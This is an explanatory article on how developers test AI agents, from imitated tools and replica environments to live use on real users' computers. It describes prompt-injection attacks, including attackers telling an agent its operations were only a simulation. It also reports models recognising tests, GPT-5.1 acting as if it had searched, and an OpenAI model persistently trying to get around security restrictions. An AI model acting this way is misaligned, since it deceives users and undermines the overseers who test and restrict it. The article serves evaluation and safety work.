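# Why AI developers test agents on real users' systems, and what can go wrong

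## What it means to test an agent live

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human input. The tools let it read and change files, run commands, operate a web browser or send messages. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies build agents for programming, office work and personal errands, and test them before and after release. Some tests use invented data in closed environments. Others run on the real computers, accounts and files of the developer's staff, invited volunteers, or customers who signed up for an unfinished version.

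### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Separate software, the *harness*, gives the model its tools, runs its actions and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for programming on a user's own computer. The harness first builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's working folder. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

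Suppose a user asks an agent to "tidy my desktop". On the first pass, the model outputs a request for a list of files, and the harness returns forty names. On the second pass, the model creates a folder called Invoices, and on the third it moves eleven files there. From then on, it is working with a desktop it has rearranged. If it deletes a signed contract on the fifth pass, mistaking it for a duplicate, the later passes continue without the contract, and the model's final message may still be that the desktop is tidy.

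Someone testing a chatbot can send a prompt, read the reply and grade it. A bad reply does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. An agent's reply is a less reliable guide to how well it did, because what matters is what the agent changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Early mistakes can also carry into later steps and compound. Any test of an agent tests both the model and its harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent.

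Repeating a test is harder too. A person who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask again, but an agent's second attempt starts with the changes the first one made, unless a tester has undone them. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run. Anthropic calculates that one that succeeds in 75% of trials will get through three trials without a failure only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

Finally, agents read material that strangers wrote, which can contain hidden instructions meant to make the agent act against the user's wishes. This is called *prompt injection*. Google lists malicious sites, embedded third-party content and user reviews among the places where such instructions can appear. On a desktop, a downloaded PDF could also contain them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an attack that may make a chatbot produce misleading text can make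 an agent with tools run unauthorized code, leak data or take an action that nobody can reverse.

### From imitated tools to general release

A *sandbox* is an environment built so that the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside it. A *production environment* consists of the systems, accounts and data that people depend on. *Live testing* means learning how an agent behaves by letting it act on production systems or real users' data. Sandbox and production are the ends of a range, and one agent can work partly in each. Codex, for example, confines the commands that run through its own shell tool. Tools that the user adds from outside servers are outside that sandbox and, as Bolin explains, have to enforce their own limits.

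The table follows "tidy my desktop" from one end of the range to the other.

| Setting | What happens when the agent deletes a file | What is real | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated tools | Software invents a reply saying that the file is gone | The model's choices; no files, accounts or user | Nothing to undo |
| Disposable container | An invented file disappears inside a sealed compartment of a computer | The commands and their effects | Discard the container |
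| Replica environment | An invented file disappears from a resettable imitation of a whole computer, with its accounts | The commands and their effects, in lifelike surroundings | Reset the replica |
| Replay test | Software supplies a result, and no file changes | A past user's request and recorded data | Nothing to undo |
| Shadow mode | A log records the proposed deletion | Today's files, accounts and user | No action to undo, but the agent has read the files |
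| Employee's laptop | The file disappears | Everything, including colleagues who share folders | Restore a backup; sent messages stay sent |
| Volunteer's laptop | The file disappears | Everything, including the volunteer's family, clients and contacts | The same, if the volunteer keeps backups |
| General release | The file disappears, possibly on many machines | Everything, for users whom nobody selected | Each user's own backups; withdrawing the software restores nothing |

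A test can combine imitated tools with real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a test system in which tools that change something return synthetic responses, while tools that only read, such as a search of the company's help articles, can stay connected to the real service. This setup doesn't test how the back-end systems would have handled a change. An imitated tool can also give a believable reply that is wrong. For example, an imitated desktop might accept an action that a real computer would refuse for lack of permission. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on simulating software services, reports that ToolEmu, a system that imitates tools to provoke risky behaviour in agents, checks its imitations for plausibility but never against a real service.

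Commands really run in a container, so a wrong deletion removes a file, though one that a tester made up. A replica also includes the agent's surroundings, such as the browser, the mail account and a half-finished order in a web shop. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a replica for the agent in its Chrome browser, with thousands of simulated websites and the same clean starting point for each run. Much of the effort in such projects goes into realism, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Google's engineers found that a prompt sending the agent to an obvious sandbox address was enough to trigger this awareness.

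A *replay test* runs a new model on recorded real requests without letting its actions take effect. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the developer takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write its own. For coding agents, OpenAI used 120,000 recorded sessions of its own employees with GPT-5.4 to preview how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Another language model imitated the tools, because OpenAI thought rerunning the sessions with real tool access could be dangerous. The user isn't present during a replay and so can't correct the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method a single-turn approximation, which may miss how user and model adapt to each other.

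Replaying an agent's recorded run can still affect live systems. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a mock replay, in which a new model receives the recorded tool outputs, from a live replay, which carries out the original plan again on live systems. *MIRAGE* points out that, for software services generally, a recording holds no answer to a request that never occurred, so in a mock replay, a model that opens a folder its predecessor ignored may get only an error. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording and replaying agent runs whose "mocked" mode substituted stored responses for the model but not for the tools. In a direct check, the replayed agent tried to open a real network connection to the machine in the recording, so replaying a task like "tidy my desktop" this way could rearrange a real desktop.

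In *shadow mode*, an agent works on current real inputs, and a log records its proposed actions, but nobody carries them out. Freshworks, a maker of customer-service software, offers this for its email agent, which processes real incoming tickets without sending customers anything. Shadow mode is a borderline case of live testing because the agent reads real data but doesn't change it. If the agent sends a private document to a model on the developer's servers, a reset can't undo that. And because no files move, an agent tidying a desktop sees the same untidy desktop each time it lists the files. After a few passes, its situation no longer resembles that of an agent doing the job, unless other software simulates the changes.

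A test's name is also an unreliable guide to whether the agent changes real data. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows on its code-hosting platform, uses "staged mode" for runs in which maintainers review proposed actions before anything is written. Its "shadow evaluation", however, updates real target objects. Readers of a test plan should therefore check what the agent will write and where.

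From the employee's laptop onwards, the agent's actions affect things that somebody needs. A moved file is easy to return if a log shows where it came from. A deleted file may be in the computer's trash, but deleting by typed command usually bypasses the trash, and the file can then be recovered only from a backup. If a cloud service synchronizes the desktop, the deletion can spread to the user's other devices and to people who share the folder. The software may be identical on all three kinds of machine, but an employee can talk to the developers in person, a volunteer has at least agreed to take part, and a member of the public may have done no more than install an update. Developers often release software to these groups in that order, which is called a staged rollout.

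### Trials, previews and private experiments

An agent can end up on a real person's computer through several practices. In a planned trial, the developer decides beforehand what it wants to learn, who takes part, what the agent may access or change, and what would end the test. GitHub applies similar reasoning when it recommends staged mode for doubts about the workflow's judgment. It recommends real writes only where maintainers need to test the write path itself, such as its permissions or how it handles simultaneous changes.

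Much use inside companies is looser than that. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began as an experiment by one engineer, Boris Cherny. He says in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview with two members of the team, that there was "no master plan". He gave the tool to the core team, then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and the company decided to offer it to outsiders after the number of daily internal users had risen steeply for days. Anthropic says formal evaluations came later, after a period of quick changes based on feedback from employees and external users. When a developer's staff use an agent for real work, before or instead of release, this is *internal deployment*. Anthropic learned from it, and Cherny was partly trying to learn how people use agents, but wanting to learn falls well short of having a test plan.

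A *research preview* is a release to real users that the developer labels as unfinished and expects to learn from. It can also be a commercial product. In October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Duet, a personal agent that watches a user's email, calendar and other apps, as a research preview. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, American subscribers to two paid plans could join a waitlist and use it at no extra charge. Users bring their own accounts and choose their own tasks, so the developer does not control what the preview will test. Labeling software as unfinished does not imply any limit on what it can access or do. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reported that Anthropic acknowledged Duet can misjudge urgency or misread context. The same preview can connect to more than 6,000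 apps and make purchases with the user's approval.

Users also try agents on their own initiative. For example, people can install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Qi and colleagues use as a case study, and connect it to their own files and accounts. This is not a developer's trial, because no developer chose the machine, set the question or arranged to collect the results. The user learns something about the agent and may publish it, but the developer may never hear of it.

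### How agents with computer access reached the public

Anthropic opened a public beta of "computer use" in October 2024. It let developers use a model that took screenshots as input and responded with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a research preview of an agent that used a web browser. Programming agents that work directly in a user's folders also came out in 2025, including Claude Code and, in April, Codex CLI. Google later previewed agentic features in Chrome.

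In 2026 the large developers turned to personal agents that stay on all day. The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Meta's Muse drew millions of downloads and that OpenAI launched its "Dots" in September, a month before Anthropic's Duet. Each Dot gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and Duet also runs on a virtual machine in the cloud. This keeps the agent away from the files on a laptop, but it is not a sandbox in the sense used here, because an agent that can send email from its user's account can affect the outside world from any machine.

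Other products work on the user's own computer. In November 2026 Google released computer use in its Gemini app for the Mac, at first in English for paying subscribers in the United States. The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS* lists sorting files into folders among its uses, so an agent that can tidy a desktop has reached general release. Users can watch a live preview, pause the agent and approve its actions. The Tech Portal's *Apple could make its own AI agent to operate your Mac* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since widened its testing of Duet and that Apple is at an early stage with its own computer-use agent. Apple has meanwhile made access harder for its rivals. In a test version of macOS 27.3, turning on ChatGPT's computer use takes 14 steps, up from four, and new screens ask users to reconsider. Apple says the change protects customers,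 but some AI companies and users see it as an attempt to slow competition.

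## What an isolated test can and cannot show

A tester can answer many questions about an agent without using a real person's computer. With invented files in a closed environment, the tester can find out whether the agent can sort forty documents into folders, or whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a PDF. As long as the isolation holds, the tester can undo any mistake by resetting the environment. An agent that fails such a test usually isn't ready for a live one. A pass is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how closely the invented setting resembles the real one in the ways that matter for the question.

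### Google's copy of the web

Google built its replica, Mirror Dimension, to test auto browse, a mode of Chrome in which an agent visits sites, scrolls through pages and fills in forms for the user. Google considers the public web a poor place to train and test agents. Sites change all the time, so two runs of the same task may not be comparable, and an agent with unrestricted access can do harm. Both problems get worse when agents take thousands of actions across hundreds of sites.

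Suppose the task is to download a podcast episode from the user's YouTube account. The user gives no address, so the model has to work out where to go. It opens YouTube's real address in a copy of Chrome running in a sandbox. The sandbox intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet and passes it to a proxy, a local program that replies with a site Google generated.

Chrome would normally block this, because criminals could use it to impersonate a bank. A browser checks each site's certificate, a digital proof of identity that must be signed by an authority the browser trusts. Google therefore installed its own signing authority in the test browser, and the proxy creates certificates as the agent moves from site to site. An outside attacker would already need administrator access to a user's computer to do this there.

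Other agents build the sites. A person describes what a visitor should be able to do, such as buy something from a shop. A research agent turns this into a specification that includes product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a checkout in several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then click through the site, look at screenshots and report faults. They check again after each repair, since it can introduce a new fault. Google built the sites this way because agents often recognised static or half-finished sites as tests.

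Engineers can plant a prompt injection in a page's text, its images or the labels meant for screen readers, at any step of a task. At first they selected the attack by adding a parameter to the page's address. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), models often inferred from the odd parameter that they were in a test, so engineers now specify the attack in a separate part of the browser's request. An engineer working by hand could craft and test a few dozen attacks a day, while the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer. A high number of generated attacks is less reassuring if most of them resemble one another and a real attacker tries something else.

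### A benchmark of everyday errands

Mirror Dimension serves one company's browser agent. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compares agents from several companies on the same errands, with 12 models run in five harnesses on 100 tasks. The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests, and a language model turned 233 of the 250 largest groups into short scenarios. Developers then built a workspace around each scenario, with emails, receipts, spreadsheets, chat logs and calendar exports. Some of the material is out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. The median workspace holds 188 files. Two people checked each environment, and two senior reviewers had to accept each finished task.

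One model could not run in one of the harnesses without changes to the harness, which left 59 combinations of model and harness. Each combination was run on every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average score.

| Result | All models and harnesses | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% |
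| Passed at least one of three attempts | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Passed all three attempts | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Failed a safety criterion | 15.7% | 9.4% |

If Astra had been equally likely to fail any task, it would have passed all three attempts on only about 24% of tasks (0.625³). It did so on twice that share, so its success depends heavily on the task. A list of the tasks an agent gets right every time is more useful for planning a live test than its average success rate.

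The scores also depend on what counts as a pass, since an attempt has to meet every criterion for the task. In one task, the agent has to use saved files to find a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, the only criterion they missed was naming the files that supported the choice. A host who only wanted a restaurant would consider nearly all 531 attempts successful.

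A safety failure can be an omission. For example, 79.5% of attempts failed a criterion that requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, but an answer that never mentions the pickup also fails it. More worryingly, 40.3% of attempts at a task about freight bills recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes another task in which 18.6% of attempts failed to conceal a confidential token for a bank upload. Even among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety requirement.

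OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. Human annotators rechecked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them. On safety, however, they confirmed only 10 of the 17 failures it had reported and overturned 3 of 84 passes. Since passes are far more common than failures, the model could have missed more failures than it wrongly reported, and the sample is too small to tell whether 15.7% is too high or too low. The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness was one of the five tested. It came first by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so this conflict of interest matters little.

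The harnesses' averages were within 2.4 points of each other, but a single model could do much better in one than in another. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes, an independent harness, and 53.2% in Claude Code. UA.News points out that the models never ran in the harnesses of Muse, Dots or Claude Duet, the personal agents that many people use. The developer of such a product would have to run the tasks on it to find out how well it performs.

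### Recording what the agent tried to do

ShellBench grades most tasks on the files that remain at the end of a run. A tester may also want to know what the agent tried to do during the run, such as upload a password file. The tester can check this safely with a *stub*, a small program that replaces a real command or service, returns a prepared reply and records what the agent asked for.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used stubs to study *skills*, packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a particular job. The study took 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious, and the other 124 could be safe if the user gave clear and limited permission. The study paired each skill with an ordinary user request and a made-up home folder containing fake passwords. Even the safest combinations of model and harness carried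 out unsafe actions in about 17% of cases.

Liu and colleagues could also use the records to distinguish agents that never noticed a danger from agents that noticed it, reported it and went ahead anyway. A developer would have to improve the judgment of an agent that misses the danger, but one that reports it and carries on might only need a harness that stops when the model raises a concern.

A stub records what an agent attempted, but not whether the attempt would have caused harm. A real server might have refused the upload, or accepted it and passed the file on to other people. Imitated tools also take work to maintain. *Screen Before You Serve*, the study of customer-service agents at the Brazilian bank Nubank, reports that most of the engineering effort went into integration, which required keeping data formats, examples and login methods consistent with the real tools. The imitations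 also couldn't show how the agent would cope with slow responses from the bank's systems.

### Tasks nobody thought of

In all of these tests, somebody decided what to include. At Google, a person chooses the journeys the agent will make through the simulated sites. ShellBench drew on real requests, but only on the largest groups of requests. Its users had agreed to share their data, and the researchers had asked them not to disclose private information. Choosing tasks in these ways is reasonable for finding out how agents handle common errands, but it leaves out unusual requests and probably many that involve a divorce, an illness or a debt.

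Tests of dangerous behaviour are narrower still. Liu and colleagues revised their tasks until a trial agent could run into the intended danger and also had a safe way to finish the job. An agent that avoids that danger might do other damage that no one set up a stub to record. The results would not show this damage, so a developer could improve the score for months without learning that the test misses it.

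### Clutter and history

Test desktops are tidier than real ones, even when their makers add mess on purpose. Someone chose each of the 188 files in a ShellBench workspace for a reason. A laptop that a family has used for five years may hold thousands of files unrelated to the request, including three versions of a will, a folder called "new new" and a shortcut to an employer's shared drive. An agent asked to tidy up could do harm by mishandling any of these, but a test would include the shortcut only if its designer thought of it.

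Quality control can make practice sites less realistic. Google's critic agents send back sites with script errors, forms that accept invalid input, or layouts that break on a small screen. Many real sites have the same faults, so unless engineers deliberately put some back, the agent practices on sites that work better than the ones its users visit.

Testers need a clean start for every run so that they can compare runs, but it also keeps mistakes from accumulating across runs. An agent that misfiles one document a day would look nearly perfect in a test of one day's work, but after a year it would have misfiled 365 documents. Testers can join runs together or start from a workspace that already looks old, but either way they have to invent months of past activity.

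### Imitated users

Agents often need to ask a question halfway through a task, and in an isolated test a language model usually answers in place of the user. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Nubank compared such simulated customers with its real ones, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each of four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. Customers wrote at least 200 words in 14.9% of the simulated conversations and 0.1% of the real ones. An agent that does well with people who explain themselves at length may do worse with customers who write only a few words.

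The simulation was still useful for choosing between versions. It ranked the best and worst of the four correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, in which the researchers just prompted a language model to play the customer, ranked the best version last. Nubank then used the better simulator to develop a successor to the card agent. In a live comparison with the old agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new one.

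That is encouraging, but four versions is a small sample, and employees of Nubank and Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, wrote the study. The live comparison tested a new agent against an old one and didn't include an agent developed without the simulator, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from simulation.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, found that changing the model that played the user made little difference. They attacked seven agents that order food, help customers in shops or book travel, for instance by hiding instructions in product descriptions. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the user in the food-delivery tasks, the ranking of the agents by how often attacks succeeded barely changed. This result may differ from Nubank's because many of these attacks don't depend on what the user says. Two language models could also play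 a user in much the same way and both be unlike a person.

Simulated users also have nothing at stake. They don't panic when a photograph disappears, and they don't click "approve" without reading when it is late and the agent has already asked many times.

### Models that recognise a test

Google disguises its sandbox to prevent evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in real ChatGPT conversations and in traditional tests, which included programming problems, mathematics questions and tests of whether a model schemes or cheats.

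| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model reads the full record and calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning dwells on how someone oversees or grades it ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80%, in alignment tests only |

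The figures near 100% measure how well the model can recognize a test. The researchers asked the separate copy directly whether the record came from a test, and the format often made the answer obvious, for example through an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model that did the task may never have considered whether it was being tested. The 5.38% for real conversations consists of false alarms, many of them from conversations in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

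The other two measures come closer to what a tester needs to know, because they concern the model's reasoning while it worked. But graders can find only what the model writes out, so they would count a model as unaware if it recognised a test without writing that down. All the measurements also come from GPT-5.2, which newer models had replaced by November 2026. The newer models' rates could be higher or lower.

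There is less evidence on whether models behave differently once they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues report that graders, working from the model's written reasoning, judged that thoughts about being tested influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. A more direct experiment would put the same model in the same situation with and without clues that it is a test, and compare what it does.

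A test could also mislead in either direction. A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, which makes the agent seem safer than it is, or it may take risks it would otherwise avoid because nothing looks real, which makes the agent seem less safe. Attackers have tried to exploit the second possibility. Mediasat reports that a group called Aur0ra repeatedly told Cursor, a programming agent, that the malicious operations were only a simulation.

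### Replaying real requests

Replay tests avoid several of these problems because they use requests that real people wrote, including any typing errors. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used replays to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. OpenAI can check these forecasts by making the same measurements on real traffic after a release, a considerable advantage over most safety tests.

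The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, although the older tests used real prompts on which earlier models had failed. Evaluation awareness was also low, and on all three measures its rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

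Replays can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Someone writing test questions would have been unlikely to think of that. Williams and colleagues showed retrospectively that their method would have caught it before the model's release.

For GPT-5.4, however, replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Many rates had barely moved, which favours that assumption. The worst forecast was again for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, and much less to changes in what people asked. They estimate that the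 largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live service.

Matching the live service is much harder when the model acts, because a recording holds no reply to a step that the old model never took. For coding agents, OpenAI gave more information to the language model that imitated the tools. It could consult the record of the original session, look up replies to similar commands in other sessions, and run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It also had read-only access to network services, although a test that reads from live services is no longer fully isolated. To check how realistic the simulation was, Williams and colleagues showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of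 the time when it had all of it, about what guessing would produce.

This shows that the imitation was plausible to a language model. A plausible list of files can still differ from the one on the disk, and after a few such differences the agent is working in a situation that never existed. The recording also becomes less useful the more the new model's actions differ from the old model's, and a model with new abilities may act very differently.

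Programming is also easier than most work to recreate in an isolated test, because programmers keep dated versions of their code. OpenAI chose sessions for which it had the complete code. Hardly anyone has a copy of their desktop, inbox and shared folders from just before each request. The ChatGPT replays left out every conversation with an attached file, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work on a personal computer.

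Isolated tests would still have two limitations even with perfect copies. People don't ask a chatbot to rearrange their files, so its old conversations are a poor guide to what they will ask of an agent that can. Replaying old conversations is also likely to miss very rare failures. If something goes catastrophically wrong once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including a case. Testers can replay more of the requests that seem dangerous and adjust their estimates for the oversampling, which helps with dangers they can already recognise in old requests.

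A further difficulty for outsiders is that the recordings belong to the developers. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. That may be accurate enough for an independent check on a chatbot, but WildChat contains no sessions in which an agent works on someone's computer.

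### A checklist before going live

The answers below assume that testers use the agent as it will ship, in its own harness.

| Question | Can an isolated test settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can the agent do this kind of task? | Yes, for tasks like those in the test. Repeat each task, and read some of the failures to see whether a user would have minded. |
| Is the new version better than the old one? | Usually, because both can start from the same state. |
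| Does it obey instructions that strangers have hidden in files or web pages? | One failure shows that it can. A pass covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried. |
| Does it try to delete, send or buy things without permission? | Yes, in the situations tested, if a stub or log records the attempt. |
| How common will a known fault be among users? | Roughly, with a replay of recent requests in a set-up that closely matches the live service. |
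| Will the real service accept the agent's actions, and what if it responds slowly or fails halfway? | Not with imitated tools. A dummy account on the real service may be enough. |
| Will users notice mistakes and read approval requests? | Not with imitated users. The test needs people, but they can work on invented files. |
| What will people ask a new kind of agent to do? | No. Old requests come from users of a different product. |
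| What happens after months in one person's files and accounts? | Only for the histories that testers thought to invent. |
| Could a rare and severe failure happen? | A test that provokes one proves that it could. A test that doesn't provoke one proves little. |

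## Why developers test on real users and systems, and the case against

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes its release as partly a safety experiment. "We released Claude Code really early because we wanted to study safety," he said in Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, a podcast interview from early 2026. According to a transcript, *The Man Who Built Claude Code Was Changed By It*, he also described three ways to study a model's safety: tracing what happens inside it, putting it in invented situations, and seeing how it behaves "in the wild". He said a model may look safe from the inside and pass its tests but still behave badly in real use.

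Cherny added that Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for four or five months before the public could, because the company wasn't sure it was safe. Anthropic later did something similar with Cowork, an agent for office work. After Cowork did well in tests, with employees and with a few customers, the company released it early to find out whether it was safe in the real world, which Cherny said is why they call it a "research preview."

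He gives more ordinary reasons in other interviews. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he says he first gave the prototype to colleagues "just out of curiosity", and he told Latent Space there was no master plan. The accounts don't contradict each other, since a company can worry about an agent while its engineers share it out of curiosity.

### More variety than a test designer can foresee

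The most common argument for live testing is that requests, machines and websites vary more than any test designer can foresee. A developer therefore has to let some real users try the agent before general release to find the failures that isolated tests miss. Anthropic made this argument in August 2025, when it began piloting an agent for the Chrome browser. The company said internal testing couldn't replicate the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

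The history of Claude Code supports the argument. Anthropic built it for programmers, but people used it to grow tomato plants, analyse their genomes, interpret an MRI scan and recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive. Cherny says Anthropic built Cowork because so many people were using Claude Code for things other than programming. Someone writing tests for a programming agent would probably not have thought of wedding photos. These uses are also a little alarming, because people were trusting an agent designed for code with medical data and irreplaceable pictures.

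Isolated tests miss some failures, but a particular live test may not find them either. Anthropic urged people in the Chrome pilot to avoid financial, medical and legal sites, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. The precaution was sensible, but it meant the pilot could reveal little about how the agent behaves on those sites. Developers face this trade-off in any cautious trial, because tighter restrictions make the trial less like the use that people worry about most.

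### People as part of the system

An agent's behavior also depends on how users phrase requests, when they interrupt and what they approve. Language models imitate users poorly, so a developer has to watch real people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this argument for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it".

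People's habits also change with experience. Anthropic studied millions of customers' interactions with its agents and concluded that effective oversight will require new ways to monitor agents after release. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. A laboratory session with new users would not have shown this change.

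However, studying users' behaviour requires real people more than it requires their real files. A developer can pay volunteers to use an agent on a spare laptop full of invented documents, and will soon learn which approval requests confuse them. It will learn less about carelessness, because people who know the files are invented have little reason to check them. Live use reveals most about the habits people form over months of working with things they care about. But a developer can also study those habits by monitoring a product it has already released, so they aren't a strong reason to release the next one early.

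### Attackers who wait for a real target

A developer that tests an agent only in isolation may prepare only for attacks it can imagine. Criminals have little reason to attack a product nobody uses, but once people rely on it, they study it and invent methods its developer hadn't considered. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's warning that malicious actors constantly develop new forms of prompt injection, and Anthropic said it wanted to consider a wider range of attacks before making its Chrome agent more widely available.

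Events later in 2025 fit this argument. In October, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. TidBITS's *Be Cautious with Agentic Web Browsers* (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that researchers had found ways, within weeks of the launch, to exploit Atlas's memory feature to inject malicious code. They also found flaws in Comet, Perplexity's rival browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), who tested seven browsers with AI features, note that many successful prompt injections followed the release of such products.

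But security researchers found the flaws in Atlas and Comet, and they can work with dummy accounts. They need access to the product, but they don't have to put ordinary customers at risk. Developers can also find new attacks themselves. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated Atlas in December 2025 after finding a new class of prompt injection internally.

A small pilot is also a poor way to learn how criminals would attack an agent, because a few hundred users are hardly worth attacking. A release to millions would attract criminals, but successful attacks would harm real customers. The argument therefore supports paying outside researchers to attack an agent before release, and continuing to monitor it afterwards, more than it supports a pilot with ordinary users.

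### Work that is not a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a developer that wants to see its normal behaviour should watch it do real work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. He was explaining why Cursor makes its training environments resemble users' computers as closely as possible, so his observation can support better simulations as well as more live testing.

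Replays of recorded requests offer much of the benefit of live testing without putting anyone's files at risk, so a developer should normally try them first. Live testing is better for long tasks, which replays reproduce poorly.

### Learning from small failures

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases a system, learns from the way people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

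1. AI systems become more powerful step by step, without a sudden leap.
2. Experience with today's systems therefore helps to make the next ones safe.
3. Developers can't predict every problem from theory and laboratory experiments.
4. If they release systems as they improve, developers and the public can learn about the problems while the stakes are lower.

OpenAI concludes that, on this view of progress, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had drawn a similar lesson from GPT-3, which it opened to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

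OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer example. The company gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught, including attempts to get around security restrictions. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

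OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases behind these claims, and it evaluated its own work. Even so, this is good evidence for limited, monitored use, because the company found a problem that its tests had missed and could stop before more people had access.

The case gives less support to the idea that each generation of models prepares developers for the next. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped when they reached a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. Years of watching the earlier models could not have shown how a persistent one would behave. OpenAI had cautioned in its 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones. The company also wrote that it might limit riskier systems to trusted users or constrained environments.

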